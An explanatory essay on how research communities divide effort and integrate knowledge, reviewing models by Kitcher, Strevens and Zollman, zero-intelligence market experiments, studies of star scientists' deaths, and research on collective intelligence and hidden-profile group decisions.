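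Machine checking does not remove the need for trust either, but it changes whom or what people must trust. In Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), the mathematician Benjamin Friedman says he believes results verified in Lean, but calls this basically an appeal to authority until he has studied the proof himself. A user of the Equational Theories Project no longer has to judge more than 50 contributors, but still depends on the checking software and on the people who chose the definitions. Others have begun the slower job of explaining the proof of the Riemann Hypothesis. Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, has published a draft guide to its methods.

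## How effort is distributed without a planner

The organizers of the Equational Theories Project posted tasks online, and contributors claimed them. In most sciences, researchers choose their own problems without such a list. If everyone picks the approach that looks best, too many may end up on the same one. Philosophers and economists have built simple models of how a community can spread its effort well without anyone directing it. In some of these models, the members are far less intelligent than any person.

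### Two methods and one prize

Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, imagines chemists trying to find the structure of a very important molecule. They can use X-ray crystallography, or they can guess and build models. Everyone agrees that crystallography is more likely to work. If every chemist chooses it for that reason and it fails, the community has nothing to fall back on.

To find a better split, Kitcher gives each method a return function, which is its chance of success when n people work on it. In one version,

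p(n) = P × (1 − e^(−kn))

Here P is the method's chance of success with unlimited workers, and k sets how quickly its chance approaches P as workers are added. Each new worker raises the chance by less than the one before. Kitcher also assumes that at most one method can succeed, so the community's chance of success is the sum of the two methods' chances.

Suppose there are 20 chemists, P is 0.6 for crystallography and 0.3 for model building, and k is 0.2 for both. The table compares three ways to divide the chemists.

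| Crystallography / model building | Chance by crystallography | Chance by model building | Community's chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 / 0 | 58.9% | 0% | 58.9% |
| 15 / 5 | 57.0% | 19.0% | 76.0% |
| 12 / 8 | 54.6% | 23.9% | 78.5% |

The last split is the best. Kitcher's formula for the ideal number of workers on the better method is (kN + ln P₁ − ln P₂) / 2k, where N is the total number, and here it gives 11.7.

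Now suppose that whoever finds the structure wins a prize, and that everyone using the successful method is equally likely to win it. If all 20 chemists use crystallography, each has a 2.9% chance. One who switches to model building has a 5.4% chance, because she is the only one using that method. Others gain by following her until 15 use crystallography and 5 build models. Each then has about a 3.8% chance, and nobody can improve it by switching. This split achieves most of the possible improvement for the community, even though none of the chemists was trying to help it.

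Competition for a prize doesn't always spread researchers across methods. In Kitcher's other return function, a method's chance of success rises slowly until it has a critical mass of workers. Suppose each method needs six people to reach its full potential, and their maximum chances of success are still 60% and 30%. With everyone on crystallography, each chemist has a 3% chance of the prize, but anyone who switched alone would have only 2.2%, so nobody leaves. If three people switched together, each would have a 5% chance. Others would then join them until both methods had enough workers, which would raise the community's chance of success from 60% to 90%. Kitcher concludes that a little local autocracy can help, because a laboratory director who changes method takes the graduate students along.

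Kitcher also uses continental drift as an example. In the 1920s and 1930s, physical arguments seemed to show that continents could not move, but Alexander du Toit and a few other geologists kept developing the theory that they did. Kitcher thinks this was better for geology than unanimous rejection, even if du Toit's own choice was unreasonable given the evidence at the time.

### Credit for being first

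Scientists usually compete for recognition more than for a single prize. Under the priority rule, the first person to make a discovery gets the credit, and later discoverers get little or none, however hard they worked. Strevens (2003) argues in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science* that the rule suits science because making the same discovery again usually adds little benefit.

Strevens compared the rule with a scheme he called Marge, which rewards people according to how much they raise their own project's chance of success. In the example with 20 chemists, Marge would produce the best split, with 12 on crystallography and 8 on model building. But if both methods could succeed independently, the best split would be 13 and 7, because some successes by model building would only duplicate a result from crystallography. Marge would still reward those duplicates and keep 8 people on model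 building. The priority rule moves more people to the stronger project, but it can move too many, as the split of 15 and 5 shows.

Muldoon and Weisberg (2011), in *Robustness and Idealization in Models of Cognitive Labor*, point out that each scientist in these models knows how many people are working on every project and how each project's chances depend on that number. They placed 500 simulated scientists at random on a surface 35 units across, with its edges joined, and let each see only the choices of those within a certain distance. The scientists were paid under the Marge reward scheme and could choose an easier or a harder project. When they could see everyone, they divided themselves well between the two projects. At a distance of 12 units or less, most chose the easier project, and below 7 units nobody chose the harder one. A scientist who sees few colleagues on a project overestimates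 how much difference she would make by joining it.

Disagreement about how hard the projects were also led to a worse split, although the effect was usually smaller. Muldoon and Weisberg argue that the priority rule would worsen the problem by drawing more people to whichever project already looked better. They also doubt that a project has an objective chance of success that scientists could know. Chemists who believed in phlogiston, a substance supposedly released by burning, were never going to discover how chemical reactions work, so their true chance was zero.

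Credit doesn't always go to the first discoverer either. Rubin and Schneider argue in *Priority and privilege in scientific discovery* that each scientist credits whoever she hears about first, which gives well-connected people an advantage. Thomas Schelling is famous for a checkerboard model of how segregation arises, but James Sakoda published a more general version earlier. The losers of a race also get some credit. Stein (2021), in work with Ryan Hill, studied races in structural biology and found that teams beaten to a result were only 2.5% less likely to publish and received 20% fewer citations. A smaller penalty for losing weakens the incentive to leave a crowded project.

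The rule can also leave useful work undone. Romero (2017) objects in *Novelty vs. Replicability* that it discourages scientists from repeating one another's experiments, since a second result earns little credit. Strevens assumes that the first result was right when he argues that a second success adds little.

### When sharing results misleads a community

A community can also lose a good idea because its members share bad luck. In *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities*, Zollman gives the example of four medical researchers comparing a new treatment with an established one. They put the chance that the new treatment is better at 0.33, 0.49, 0.51 and 0.66, and each works on the treatment she favours, so only the last two test the new one. The new treatment is in fact better, but both get a discouraging result, which has a probability of 0.4 if the treatment is better and 0.6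 if it is worse.

By Bayes' rule, each such result multiplies the odds that the new treatment is better by 0.4/0.6, or two thirds. The most optimistic researcher started with odds of 0.66 to 0.34. If she learns of both results, her estimate falls to 0.46 and she stops testing the new treatment, as do the others, so nobody can discover the mistake. If she had known only her own result, her estimate would have been about 0.56 and she would have continued. The chance of two discouraging results is 0.4 × 0.4, or 16%.

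Zollman then simulated larger groups, arranged either in a cycle, where each researcher sees the results of two neighbours, or in a complete network, where everyone sees all the results. The cycle was more likely to settle on the better treatment but took much longer. He also tested every possible network of up to six people and found that those with fewer connections were generally slower but more reliable. Unlucky results reached fewer people in these networks, so somebody was more likely to keep testing the treatment that had produced them.

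*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) showed that this advantage depends on how hard the problem is. In Zollman's simulations, the old treatment worked 50% of the time and the new one 50.1%, a difference that is very hard to detect. Rosenstock and colleagues simulated groups of ten researchers, each treating 1,000 patients per round. When the new treatment worked 51% of the time, the cycle's advantage was less than two percentage points, and at 52.5% it disappeared.

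Larger groups also needed less protection from bad luck. With 100 researchers and Zollman's original success rates, the complete network was right in 99.12% of runs and the cycle in all of them. The complete network took an average of 20 rounds, and the cycle took 1,977. The cycle's advantage in accuracy was greatest when researchers were few, collected little data at a time and compared treatments that were nearly equal. *Temporal Network Epistemology* (2022) similarly reports that simulated groups reached a wrong consensus only when everyone was connected and the problem was difficult.

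Rosenstock and colleagues never saw the effect reverse in this type of model, so their result limits Zollman's finding without contradicting it. They add that there are better remedies than withholding data, such as requiring more evidence before abandoning a treatment or keeping some stubborn researchers who go on testing it. Zollman reached a related conclusion in *The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity*, where either limited information or extreme initial beliefs kept researchers testing both options for long enough. When he combined the two conditions, the researchers never agreed. In a later review, *Beliefs and Social Networks* (2025), he writes that even whether more connections are good or bad has no single answer.

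### Diverse groups and the best individuals

In Zollman's models, diversity helps because someone keeps testing an unpopular option. Lu Hong and Scott Page (2004) proposed another benefit in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*. People who search in different ways get stuck in different places, so one may be able to continue where another has stopped.

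Suppose there are five possible designs, A to E, worth 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100 points. Ann can get from A, B or C to D, but no further. Bob can get from D to E, but can't improve any of the others. Averaged over all five starting points, Ann scores 84 and Bob 64. A second person just like Ann would add nothing to her score, but Ann and Bob together always reach E and score 100.

Hong and Page's theorem extends this to a large pool of problem solvers. It assumes that no solver makes a solution worse, and that some type of solver can improve every solution except the best. A large enough pool contains many copies of the best type, so a team of the top performers consists entirely of those copies and gets stuck where one of them would alone. A large enough random team includes every type and always finds the best solution.

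In *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014), the mathematician Abigail Thompson found an error in the formal statement of Hong and Page's theorem. She argued that the corrected version is trivial, because its assumptions guarantee that a team containing everyone will beat a team of clones. That guarantee doesn't show that a real organization should prefer a random group to its best people. In Hong and Page's simulation, agents searched for high numbers around a ring, and random teams did slightly better than teams of the best individuals. Thompson attributed this advantage to randomness.

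Daniel Singer replied in *Diversity, Not Randomness, Trumps Ability* (2019). He built teams with as many different search methods as possible, and they did better than random teams, so diversity explained the simulation's results better than randomness did. His reply does not make the theorem less trivial. *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities* (2019), by Patrick Grim, Singer and others, varied how random the ring was. Hong and Page had given each position a value unrelated to its neighbours', so an agent that did well on one ring had little advantage on the next. When neighbouring positions had similar values, skill carried over better and teams of the best individuals could win.

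The agents in these simulations follow a few fixed rules for where to look next. They succeed as a team because they can all immediately tell which of two solutions is better, much as Simon's safe-cracker can hear a click. The ATLAS muon panel had no immediate way to tell which solution was better.

### Markets with random traders

The clearest case of order in a group whose members have almost no intelligence comes from economics. In *Allocative Efficiency of Markets with Zero-Intelligence Traders* (1993), Dhananjay Gode and Shyam Sunder replaced the people in an experimental market with programs that chose prices at random. The market was a double auction, where buyers call out bids, sellers call out asking prices, and a trade takes place when a bid meets an asking price. Each buyer had a private value for the item and each seller a private cost. The programs had no memory or strategy and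 did not learn.

Gode and Sunder measured efficiency, the total gain from trade as a share of the largest gain possible. When the rules prevented programs from trading at a loss, average efficiency was close to 99%, about the same as in markets with human traders. Without that rule, average efficiency fell below 80%.

An invented market shows why the restriction matters so much. Two buyers value an item at 150 and 90, and two sellers have costs of 50 and 110. The largest possible gain is 100, from a single trade between the first buyer and the first seller. The other two can't trade with each other because nobody may trade at a loss. The only possible mistake is for the first buyer to trade with the second seller and the second buyer with the first seller, which produces two gains of 40, or 80 in total. Efficiency is never below 80%, as long as trading continues until no more trades are possible.

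Even when prices are random, the best trade is also the most likely to happen first. Suppose the market repeatedly picks a buyer and a seller at random. The buyer bids a random amount between 0 and her value, and the seller asks a random amount between his cost and 200. The best pair agrees in 22% of its meetings, and each of the two inferior pairs in about 6%, so the best trade happens first about 65% of the time. Average efficiency is 93%, although no trader is trying to make the market efficient.

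Gode and Sunder also found that prices tended towards the equilibrium, the price at which supply equals demand. Dave Cliff and Janet Bruten showed in *Zero is Not Enough* (1997) that this depended on the supply and demand Gode and Sunder had chosen. Suppose ten buyers each value an item at 150, and five sellers each have a cost of 50. Competition among the buyers should push the price up to 150. But if the market picks random pairs as before, and those who agree trade at the midpoint of their two prices, the average price is only 100. All five items still sell and efficiency is still 100%, but the price does not reflect that buyers outnumber sellers two to one, so it would be a poor guide for a manufacturer deciding whether to produce more.

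Cliff and Bruten gave each trader a simple rule for adjusting its profit margin in response to recent bids, offers and trades. These "zero-intelligence-plus" traders came much closer to the equilibrium price than random traders did, but they were still far from generally intelligent. The failure of random traders therefore does not count against the stronger claim. It shows that members may need a little learning for one job and none for another.

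### Where the options come from

The double auction supports the stronger claim for matching buyers with sellers. Gode and Sunder did the rest of the work by writing the trading rules, giving each program a value or cost, and choosing a setting where price alone could settle every deal. Scientific results rarely fit together so easily. A trade between one pair doesn't change what the item is worth to anyone else, whereas at ATLAS a change to the magnet affected everything inside it.

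The models of science also start with the options in place. Kitcher's chemists choose between two existing methods. Zollman's researchers don't know whether the new treatment is better or worse, but they know exactly how well it will work in either case. *Epistemic Landscapes and the Division of Cognitive Labor*, by Weisberg and Muldoon, is more realistic because its simulated scientists explore an unknown landscape of approaches in search of the most significant ones. But the modellers still decided in advance which approaches existed and how significant each was.

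This limits what the models can show about teams of varied AI systems, though some people use the models to recommend such teams. Simple agents might divide their effort well between known methods if they received reliable signals about each method's progress. But du Toit could keep defending continental drift only because Alfred Wegener had already proposed it, and none of these models explains how a community would come up with such a theory.

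## How much depends on star scientists and generalists

The chemists in Kitcher's model are interchangeable, so their community loses little if one leaves. Real communities contain people who are harder to replace, such as Jim Kent, who wrote the program that assembled the first draft of the human genome. If a few such people do most of the integrating, organization explains less of a community's success than it seems to.

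Economists have investigated how much depends on star scientists by studying what happens to research after someone dies early. Simply comparing scientists who work with stars to those who don't would mislead, because stars tend to choose able collaborators. A sudden death, however, ends a collaboration for reasons unrelated to how the research was going. Economists can then use a method called difference in differences, which compares the change in the survivors' output with the change among similar people whose collaborators lived. Suppose the survivors go from ten papers a year to nine, while the comparison group goes from ten to eleven. The estimated effect of the death is a loss of two papers a year.

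A loss of output doesn't by itself show what the dead person had contributed. There are at least four possibilities, and each should leave a different trace:

- **Ideas.** People working on the same topics should suffer most.
- **Integration.** The greatest loss should be in teams that relied on the star to make different members' work fit together.
- **Money.** Collaborators of the best-funded stars should lose more than others.
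- **Gatekeeping.** If the star influenced who received grants or published in good journals, favoured colleagues should lose and outsiders should gain.

### What a star's collaborators lose

*Superstar Extinction* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang, 2008) began with 10,349 elite life scientists, about 5% of the profession, chosen for their funding, citations, patents or honours. Of these, 112 died suddenly between 1979 and 2003, while aged 67 or younger and still active in research. These 112 stars had an average of 47 coauthors each on the faculty of American medical schools. The study closely matched 96% of the 5,267 coauthors to people who had worked with stars who lived.

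After a star's death, the coauthors' output, weighted by how often each journal's articles are cited, fell by 8.2% relative to the comparison group. The estimate is quite uncertain, with a 95% range of roughly 4% to 13%. Some of the lost papers would have been written with the star, but the coauthors' output without the star also fell, by about 5%. The loss took three or four years to become statistically clear, and their output did not recover. On average, more than nine years had passed since a coauthor's last paper with the star, so abandoned projects cannot explain most of the loss.

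Azoulay and colleagues then checked whether some groups of coauthors had lost more than others. The percentages below combine the study's published coefficients. "Closest", "most cited", "best funded" and "best connected" each refer to the top quarter.

| What it tests | Group | Its loss | Loss of the comparison group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideas | Coauthors whose topics were closest to the star's | 17% | 6% |
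| Ideas | Coauthors of the most cited stars | 11% | 3% |
| Integration | Coauthors with ten or more joint papers | 10% | 7% (one or two joint papers) |
| Integration or gatekeeping | Coauthors of the best connected stars | 9% | 6% |
| Money | Coauthors of the best funded stars | 9% | 7% |
| Gatekeeping | The star's former trainees | 3% | 8% |

For the first group the paper itself gives 12.2%, which appears to be only the extra loss compared with other coauthors.

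The study concludes that the stars had mainly supplied ideas. The pattern fits this conclusion, but only the difference in the first row is statistically significant by the usual threshold, and only barely. The estimated difference for funding is small but so imprecise that the true difference could be as large as the one for topics. The researchers also warn that they could not test whether stars had influenced journal editors on their coauthors' behalf.

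Integration is even harder to isolate. A "best connected" star lies on many of the shortest paths between other elite scientists in the coauthor network. Such a person might explain one group's work to another, or might introduce people who can help each other's careers. Long collaborations may involve more integration, but they also involve more shared ideas.

The result for topics suggests that most of these stars mattered more within a specialty than between specialties. If a typical star had mainly connected unlike specialties, coauthors whose topics were distant from the star's should have lost the most, but the greatest losses were among those who worked on similar topics. Some of the 112 may still have been important integrators, since the study reports averages.

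### When outsiders move in

*Superstar Extinction* followed only coauthors, so it could not show whether a whole field suffers when its star dies. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) studied 452 elite life scientists who died while still active, some suddenly and others after an illness. The title comes from physicist Max Planck's remark that a new theory wins because its opponents eventually die.

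To define a field, the researchers took each paper that the star had published as head of a laboratory in the last five years of life. They then found other papers on similar topics with a tool in PubMed, a database of biomedical research. The tool compares keywords and the words in titles and abstracts, and does not use authorship or citations. The resulting fields are very narrow. For one paper by the yeast biologist Ira Herskowitz, the tool returned 72 related articles. The researchers compared these 3,076 fields with 31,142 similar fields whose stars were still alive.

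After a star died, former collaborators published 20.7% fewer papers in the field, while everyone else published 8.6% more. Collaborators had written only about 11% of the papers, so the increase outweighs the decrease:

0.11 × (−20.7%) + 0.89 × 8.6% ≈ +5.4%

The study's direct estimate for the whole field is similar, at 5.2%, but too imprecise to rule out no change. The clearest growth was in influential work. The number of papers by non-collaborators that ended up among the most cited 1% rose by about 38%, while the number of little-cited papers hardly changed.

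The new papers came mostly from scientists who had done little or no previous work in the field, though they were not usually beginners. They worked on the field's central topics, but drew on newer research and cited work from outside the field. Azoulay and colleagues found no sign that they had overturned what the field believed.

The stars rarely held the obvious positions of power from which to keep outsiders out. In their last five years, only three of the 452 sat on the panels that review grant applications to the US National Institutes of Health, and another three were journal editors. The number of papers by outsiders grew by about 13% after the death of a highly cited star, compared with about 4% after the death of a less cited one. The researchers suggest that outsiders had been reluctant to challenge a leading figure, even if that person did nothing to stop them.

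The star's collaborators may have had more direct control. The number of papers by outsiders increased less in fields where these collaborators sat on grant panels, received much of the funding or wrote many journal editorials. The increase was also smaller where researchers already in the field often wrote papers together. Many of these differences are statistically uncertain, and the fields in each group may have differed in other ways. The study can distinguish a star's formal power from that of close colleagues, but it cannot identify exactly what kept outsiders away.

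The two studies can both be right. The star may have been an irreplaceable source of ideas for collaborators, as the earlier study describes, and the field could still gain when people with different ideas moved in. The newcomers' total output did not rise, so the papers they wrote in the star's field replaced work they would have done elsewhere. The growth after a death also doesn't show that the star had been harmful, because the study cannot measure what the field would have been like if the star had never worked in it.

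The recovery matters for the stronger claim because it depended on scientists changing subject. They had to learn enough about a new field to contribute to its main questions, although the fields were so narrow that some scientists may have moved only to a closely related one. A community of tools that could each work in only one field could not recover this way. Someone would have to adapt an existing tool or build a new one, as Drexler's development services are meant to do.

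Both studies cover only the life sciences, where most laboratories are fairly small and independent. Azoulay and colleagues expect a different pattern in fields that depend on expensive shared equipment, because the rules for using it are likely to favour insiders. The two studies are therefore weak evidence of how ATLAS would cope with losing a leading physicist.

### Partners who are not stars

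A person can be hard to replace without being famous. In *Team-Specific Capital and Innovation*, Jaravel, Petkova and Bell (2018) used American patent and tax records to study 4,714 inventors who died at 60 or younger. These inventors had made an average of 2.5 patent applications by the time they died, compared with about 12 for their surviving co-inventors, so the person who died was usually not the leading inventor in the partnership.

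The study matched each inventor who died with a living inventor born in the same year who had the same number of patent applications. It then compared 14,150 surviving co-inventors of the dead with 13,350 co-inventors of the living. Eight years after the death, the survivors were producing 15% less, with patents weighted by how often later patents cited them. They also earned 4% less, a difference of about $7,000 a year.

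Jaravel and colleagues found that the loss was greater where two people had collaborated intensively, and that most of it consisted of inventions they could no longer make together. To check whether the loss came from disruption at the dead inventor's company, they looked at inventors who had worked there but had never shared a patent with the person who died. To check whether it came from damage to a wider network of contacts, they looked at people who had worked with the dead inventor's partners but never with the inventor. They concluded that neither was the main cause.

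They call what disappeared "team-specific capital", meaning skills, experience and knowledge that are useful only with a particular partner. Two people might be a good match from the start, in which case the partnership would be worth about as much in its first year as in its tenth. Or they might learn to work together over several projects. Partnerships became more valuable with experience, which favours the second explanation.

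Of these studies, this one comes closest to measuring integration. A company can replace an inventor who dies with someone who has the same qualifications, but she will not know how her new partner describes a problem or which of his estimates to distrust. An interface document can record some of that knowledge, if anyone realizes it is worth recording. However, the study cannot completely separate the loss of this knowledge from the loss of ideas, since the partner who died had also contributed to the inventions.

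Close collaboration made a clearer difference here than it did among the stars' coauthors, possibly because a typical coauthor had written only one paper with the star, often many years before. That coauthor could still benefit from the star's ideas, but the two had built up little experience of working together that could be lost.

*Reconceptualizing Stars* (Alexander Oettl, 2012) distinguished productive scientists from helpful ones, measuring helpfulness by how often other immunologists thanked a person in their acknowledgements. After a helpful scientist died, coauthors' papers declined in quality, though not in number. When a productive scientist who had given little help died, there was no clear effect on coauthors. Jaravel and colleagues put the decline Oettl found at 16%, about twice the figure in *Superstar Extinction*. A ranking based on publications alone could therefore miss some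 of the people a community most needs. Still, scientists may be thanked for an idea, a criticism or loaned materials, so helpfulness is not a direct measure of integration either.

### What breadth adds

None of these studies selected people for breadth. A generalist has experience in several fields, whereas a star may have spent an entire career in one. The economist Benjamin Jones argued in 2009 that the "burden of knowledge" is making broad individual expertise harder to achieve. As a field accumulates knowledge, each newcomer can master a smaller share of it, so researchers specialize and work in teams.

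Specialization does not necessarily make generalists less useful. In *The Renaissance Man Is Not Dead!*, Eduardo Melero and Neus Palomeras (2015) studied teams of inventors and found that generalists added most when it was uncertain which knowledge would be useful. That makes sense because a team that knows what it needs can recruit the right specialists, but otherwise it helps to have someone who can recognize a promising approach from another field.

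Larger teams divide their work more finely. Carolin Haeussler and Henry Sauermann (2020) showed this in *Division of Labor in Collaborative Knowledge Production*, using published statements of what each author had done. A member who does only one task has less chance to see how it affects the other tasks, so a large team may leave integration to a few people.

A community need not leave integration to one person at the top. *Flat Teams Drive Scientific Innovation* (Fengli Xu, Lingfei Wu and James Evans, 2022) compared teams by the share of members who had helped to lead the research. Flat teams, where that share was high, produced more novel work, while hierarchical teams more often developed existing ideas. This fits the design history of ATLAS, where many people knew something about a neighbouring subsystem. But teams are not formed at random. People with an unusual idea may prefer to work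 as equals, while a project with a settled plan may be easier to run as a hierarchy.

Even a study that found little benefit from generalists would show only that a team can manage without people of broad experience, not without general intelligence, which its specialists also have.

### Losing one generalist and losing them all

If a community recovers from the loss of one generalist, it may be tempting to conclude that it doesn't need generalists. That doesn't follow, because the others may have taken over the work. Suppose a project has ten people who each have an independent 30% chance of noticing that two subsystems will conflict. The chance that at least one of them notices is

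1 − 0.7¹⁰ ≈ 97.2%

With nine such people, the chance is still 96.0%. Losing one of the ten lowers it by just over one percentage point, but losing all ten lowers it to zero. An economist who studied only single deaths in such projects would find that each generalist hardly mattered.

The design of the studies makes this limitation unavoidable. The 112 stars in *Superstar Extinction* were about 1% of the elite scientists on its list, and they died over 25 years. At any given time, almost all the others were still working. The comparison group belonged to the same scientific community, so anything that both groups received from the remaining stars and generalists cancels out, and the studies measure only the effect of having one such person fewer.

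Fabian Waldinger studied a case in which a community lost many researchers at once, the Nazi government's dismissal of Jewish scientists. Jaravel and colleagues report his finding that losing a coauthor of average quality reduced a researcher's publication record by 13% in physics and 16.5% in chemistry. He found no wider loss among colleagues at the same university. The dismissals were a far larger shock than a single death, but German universities still had many capable scientists, some of them presumably with broad knowledge, so the study does not show what would have happened without any such scientists.

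The invented example also assumes that a community loses its generalists independently. But mathematicians had reason to fear losing all of the few ageing experts on finite simple groups within a few years. A single expert might have been replaceable while the others could still explain the proof to a successor.

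## Whether group ability reduces to member ability

Economists who study scientists' deaths can measure what a community loses when one member dies. Psychologists have asked a related question about small groups, which is whether the abilities of the members fully explain the ability of the group. If they do, organization adds little, and a group whose members have limited ability will have limited ability too.

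### Extracting a factor from group scores

People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, even when the tests look very different. Charles Spearman documented this in 1904, and psychologists summarize the pattern with a general factor, g, the weighted combination of a person's test scores that captures the most variation between people.

In *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups*, Woolley, Chabris and colleagues (2010) applied the same method to groups. In their first study, 40 groups of three people worked for up to five hours on tasks that included visual puzzles, brainstorming, a moral judgment, a shopping plan and typing. The second study used 152 groups of two to five people, bringing the total to 699 participants.

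The method starts from the correlation between the groups' scores on each pair of tasks. A correlation of 0 means that one score is no guide to the other, and a correlation of 1 means that they rise together exactly. Squaring it gives the share of variation that the two scores have in common. If k tasks all have the same correlation r with one another, the first factor accounts for this share of the total variation:

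(1 + (k − 1) × r) / k

In the first study, the correlations between five tasks averaged 0.28. If they had all been equal, the first factor would have accounted for (1 + 4 × 0.28) / 5, or about 42%, of the variance. They were unequal, and the first factor accounted for 43%, with 18% for the next. In the second study, the figures were 44% and 20%. The first factor usually accounts for 30–50% of the variance in tests of individuals, so Woolley and colleagues concluded that groups have a general ability too, which they called collective intelligence, or c.

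By the same formula, however, five uncorrelated tasks would still give a first factor of 20%. And c reflected some tasks much better than others. In the first study, it correlated at 0.86 with the visual puzzles and 0.80 with typing, but only 0.42 with moral judgment and 0.38 with brainstorming.

A better test is whether c predicts performance on a task not used to calculate it. In the first study, each group also played checkers against a computer, and c had a correlation of 0.52 with the result, accounting for 27% of the variation. In the second study, the groups designed a building under strict rules, and the correlation was 0.28, accounting for 8% of the variation.

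### What went with a high score

Woolley and colleagues then looked for characteristics of groups that went with a high c. Across both studies, they found these correlations:

| Characteristic of the group | Correlation with c |
|---|---|
| Average intelligence of members | 0.15 |
| Intelligence of the highest-scoring member | 0.19 |
| Proportion of women | 0.23 |
| Average social sensitivity | 0.26 |
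| Unequal turn-taking in conversation | −0.41 |

The test of social sensitivity asked people to judge emotions from photographs of eyes. Women scored higher on it, which explained much of the link between c and the proportion of women in a group. Only some groups wore the badges that recorded who spoke. Group cohesion, motivation and satisfaction did not predict c.

The difference between 0.15 and 0.26 is small enough to have arisen by chance in a sample of this size, although these results became well known as evidence that intelligent groups don't need especially intelligent members. The groups were also formed at random, which makes members' intelligence look less important because random groups differ less in average intelligence than individuals do. IQ scores have a standard deviation of 15 points, but the averages of random groups of three have a standard deviation of only 15/√3, or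 about 8.7.

*Reading the Mind in the Eyes or Reading between the Lines* reports a replication by the original team, in which the first factor accounted for 49% of the variation in groups that met face to face and 41% in groups that communicated only by typing. The eye test predicted c equally well in both. Since members of the typing groups couldn't see each other's eyes, the test must reflect something broader than reading faces. It may partly measure vocabulary, because test-takers have to choose the right word for each expression.

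### How much members' intelligence explains

The strongest challenge came from Bates and Gupta's *Smart groups of smart people* (2016). In three studies with 312 people, they too found that one factor accounted for much of the variation in group scores, but they concluded that members' IQ explained around 80% of the differences in that factor. For a single predictor, that means a correlation of about 0.89. They could explain their results without a separate collective intelligence.

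Credé and Howardson (2017), in *The Structure of Group Task Performance*, doubted that a general factor existed. They reanalysed six samples and found that some tasks had little or no correlation with the others, so one factor could not explain much of the variation across a wide range of tasks. Woolley, Kim and Malone (2018), who support the idea of a general factor, disputed this in *Measuring Collective Intelligence in Groups*.

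Rowe, Hattie and Hester (2021), in *g versus c*, reviewed 14 studies of c, the proposed general factor in group ability. Of the 171 correlations between group tasks they could examine, 95% were positive, which favours a general factor of some kind. But every attempt by Woolley or her collaborators to reproduce c succeeded, while every independent attempt failed at least in part. The average correlation between members' IQ and c was 0.10 in the original team's studies and 0.32 in the independent ones. About 80% of the studies were too small to reliably detect the effects they were looking for.

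Rowe and colleagues also compared how well c and members' average IQ predicted performance on separate tasks. The pooled correlation was 0.26 for c and 0.06 for average IQ. That appears to support Woolley's team, but three earlier meta-analyses of group performance had found an average correlation of 0.28 for IQ. The results for c and IQ also came from different sets of studies, and Woolley's team conducted all but one of the studies that tested c.

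The fullest answer to the critics is *Quantifying collective intelligence in human groups* (Riedl, Kim and colleagues, 2021), a pooled analysis of 22 studies with 5,279 people in 1,356 groups. It found strong support for a general factor, c. The way a group collaborated was the best predictor of c, followed by members' individual skill and then the group's composition. According to a Carnegie Mellon University news release, collaboration mattered about twice as much as skill. Woolley was among the researchers, so the analysis is not independent confirmation. It also gives individual skill a larger role than the 2010 paper did. Able people may collaborate better, so the ranking cannot show how much of the benefit comes from collaboration itself.

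Much of the disagreement may come from the choice of tasks. Bates and Gupta gave groups problems like those in IQ tests, whereas Woolley's team included negotiation and typing. In *A recipe for dyadic collective intelligence for well-structured tasks*, Blanchard, Aidman and colleagues (2025) tested 105 pairs of Australian students on problems with a single correct answer. The average intelligence of a pair's members correlated at 0.65 with their collective score, accounting for 42% of its variation. Members' confidence and social sensitivity also helped predict the score, but equal turn-taking did not.

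The correlation was probably higher because one test, a set of visual patterns with a missing piece, measured both individual and group intelligence. Students did half of its problems alone and the other half with a partner. They averaged 69% alone and 80% together. On another test, the average rose from 48% to 70%, although the students were answering the same questions a second time. In one question, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but anyone who sees that it costs 5 cents can prove it to a partner by adding $0.05 and $1.05. On questions like this, a pair can do as well as its better member.

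A group can outscore its average member even if the members never talk. Rowe and colleagues describe an experiment by Michal Kosinski and others, who took people's separate answers to an intelligence test and used the most common answer to each question as the group's. Individuals had an average IQ of 122, and groups of 12 scored the equivalent of 145. Counting votes requires almost no intelligence, but each voter had already tried to solve the whole problem. The gain came from cancelling out errors, not from combining different specialists' contributions.

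### When a group has the facts and still chooses wrongly

Psychologists call a group decision task a hidden profile if the facts that favour the best option are scattered among the members, so that each member's own information favours a worse one. These tasks resemble the problems of a scientific collaboration more closely than IQ tests do.

Suppose three astronomers are choosing between a northern and a southern site for a telescope, and every advantage counts equally. The northern site has four advantages, and all three astronomers know all of them. The southern site has six, but each astronomer knows a different two. Each of them therefore counts four advantages for the north and two for the south. They would all vote for the north, although together they know of six advantages for the south.

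Discussion should solve this, but it tends to favour facts that everyone already knows. If each person who knows a fact has a probability p of mentioning it, and n people know it, the chance that it comes up is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each astronomer has a 30% chance of mentioning any fact she knows (p = 0.3), a fact known to all three has a 66% chance of coming up, and a fact known to only one has a 30% chance. On average, they will hear 2.6 advantages of the northern site and 1.8 of the southern one, so the conversation seems to confirm their first impression. To prefer the south, an astronomer must hear at least three of the four southern advantages she didn't know, which has about an 8% chance of happening. If everyone made a point of reporting what they knew, and p rose to 0.8 as a result, that chance would be 82%, and the same three people would probably choose correctly with the same knowledge.

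Lu, Yuan and McLeod (2012) pooled 65 hidden-profile studies conducted over 25 years. Groups discussed shared facts much more than unshared ones, and they were far less likely to find the best option than groups whose members all had the complete information. Decisions improved with information coverage, the proportion of unshared facts that a group brought up.

Sharing the facts is not always enough, because people tend to give more weight to evidence for the option they already prefer. By one estimate, almost half of all groups would still fail if their members exchanged every relevant fact. *Uncovering hidden profiles* reports that groups made better decisions when someone had to argue against the favoured option (devil's advocacy) than when they discussed the options freely. The groups using devil's advocacy also had more personal conflict, which could make a decision harder to carry out.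 ATLAS's calorimeter panel got a similar benefit from rival teams that actually disagreed.

*Process gains in group decision making* suggests measuring what discussion adds by comparing the quality of the group's decision with the average quality of the decisions its members would make before they talk. In the telescope example, none of the astronomers would choose correctly alone, so any success must come from what they do together. Here group ability does not reduce to each member's ability to find the answer, but it still depends on members who can explain a fact, see why it matters and change their minds.

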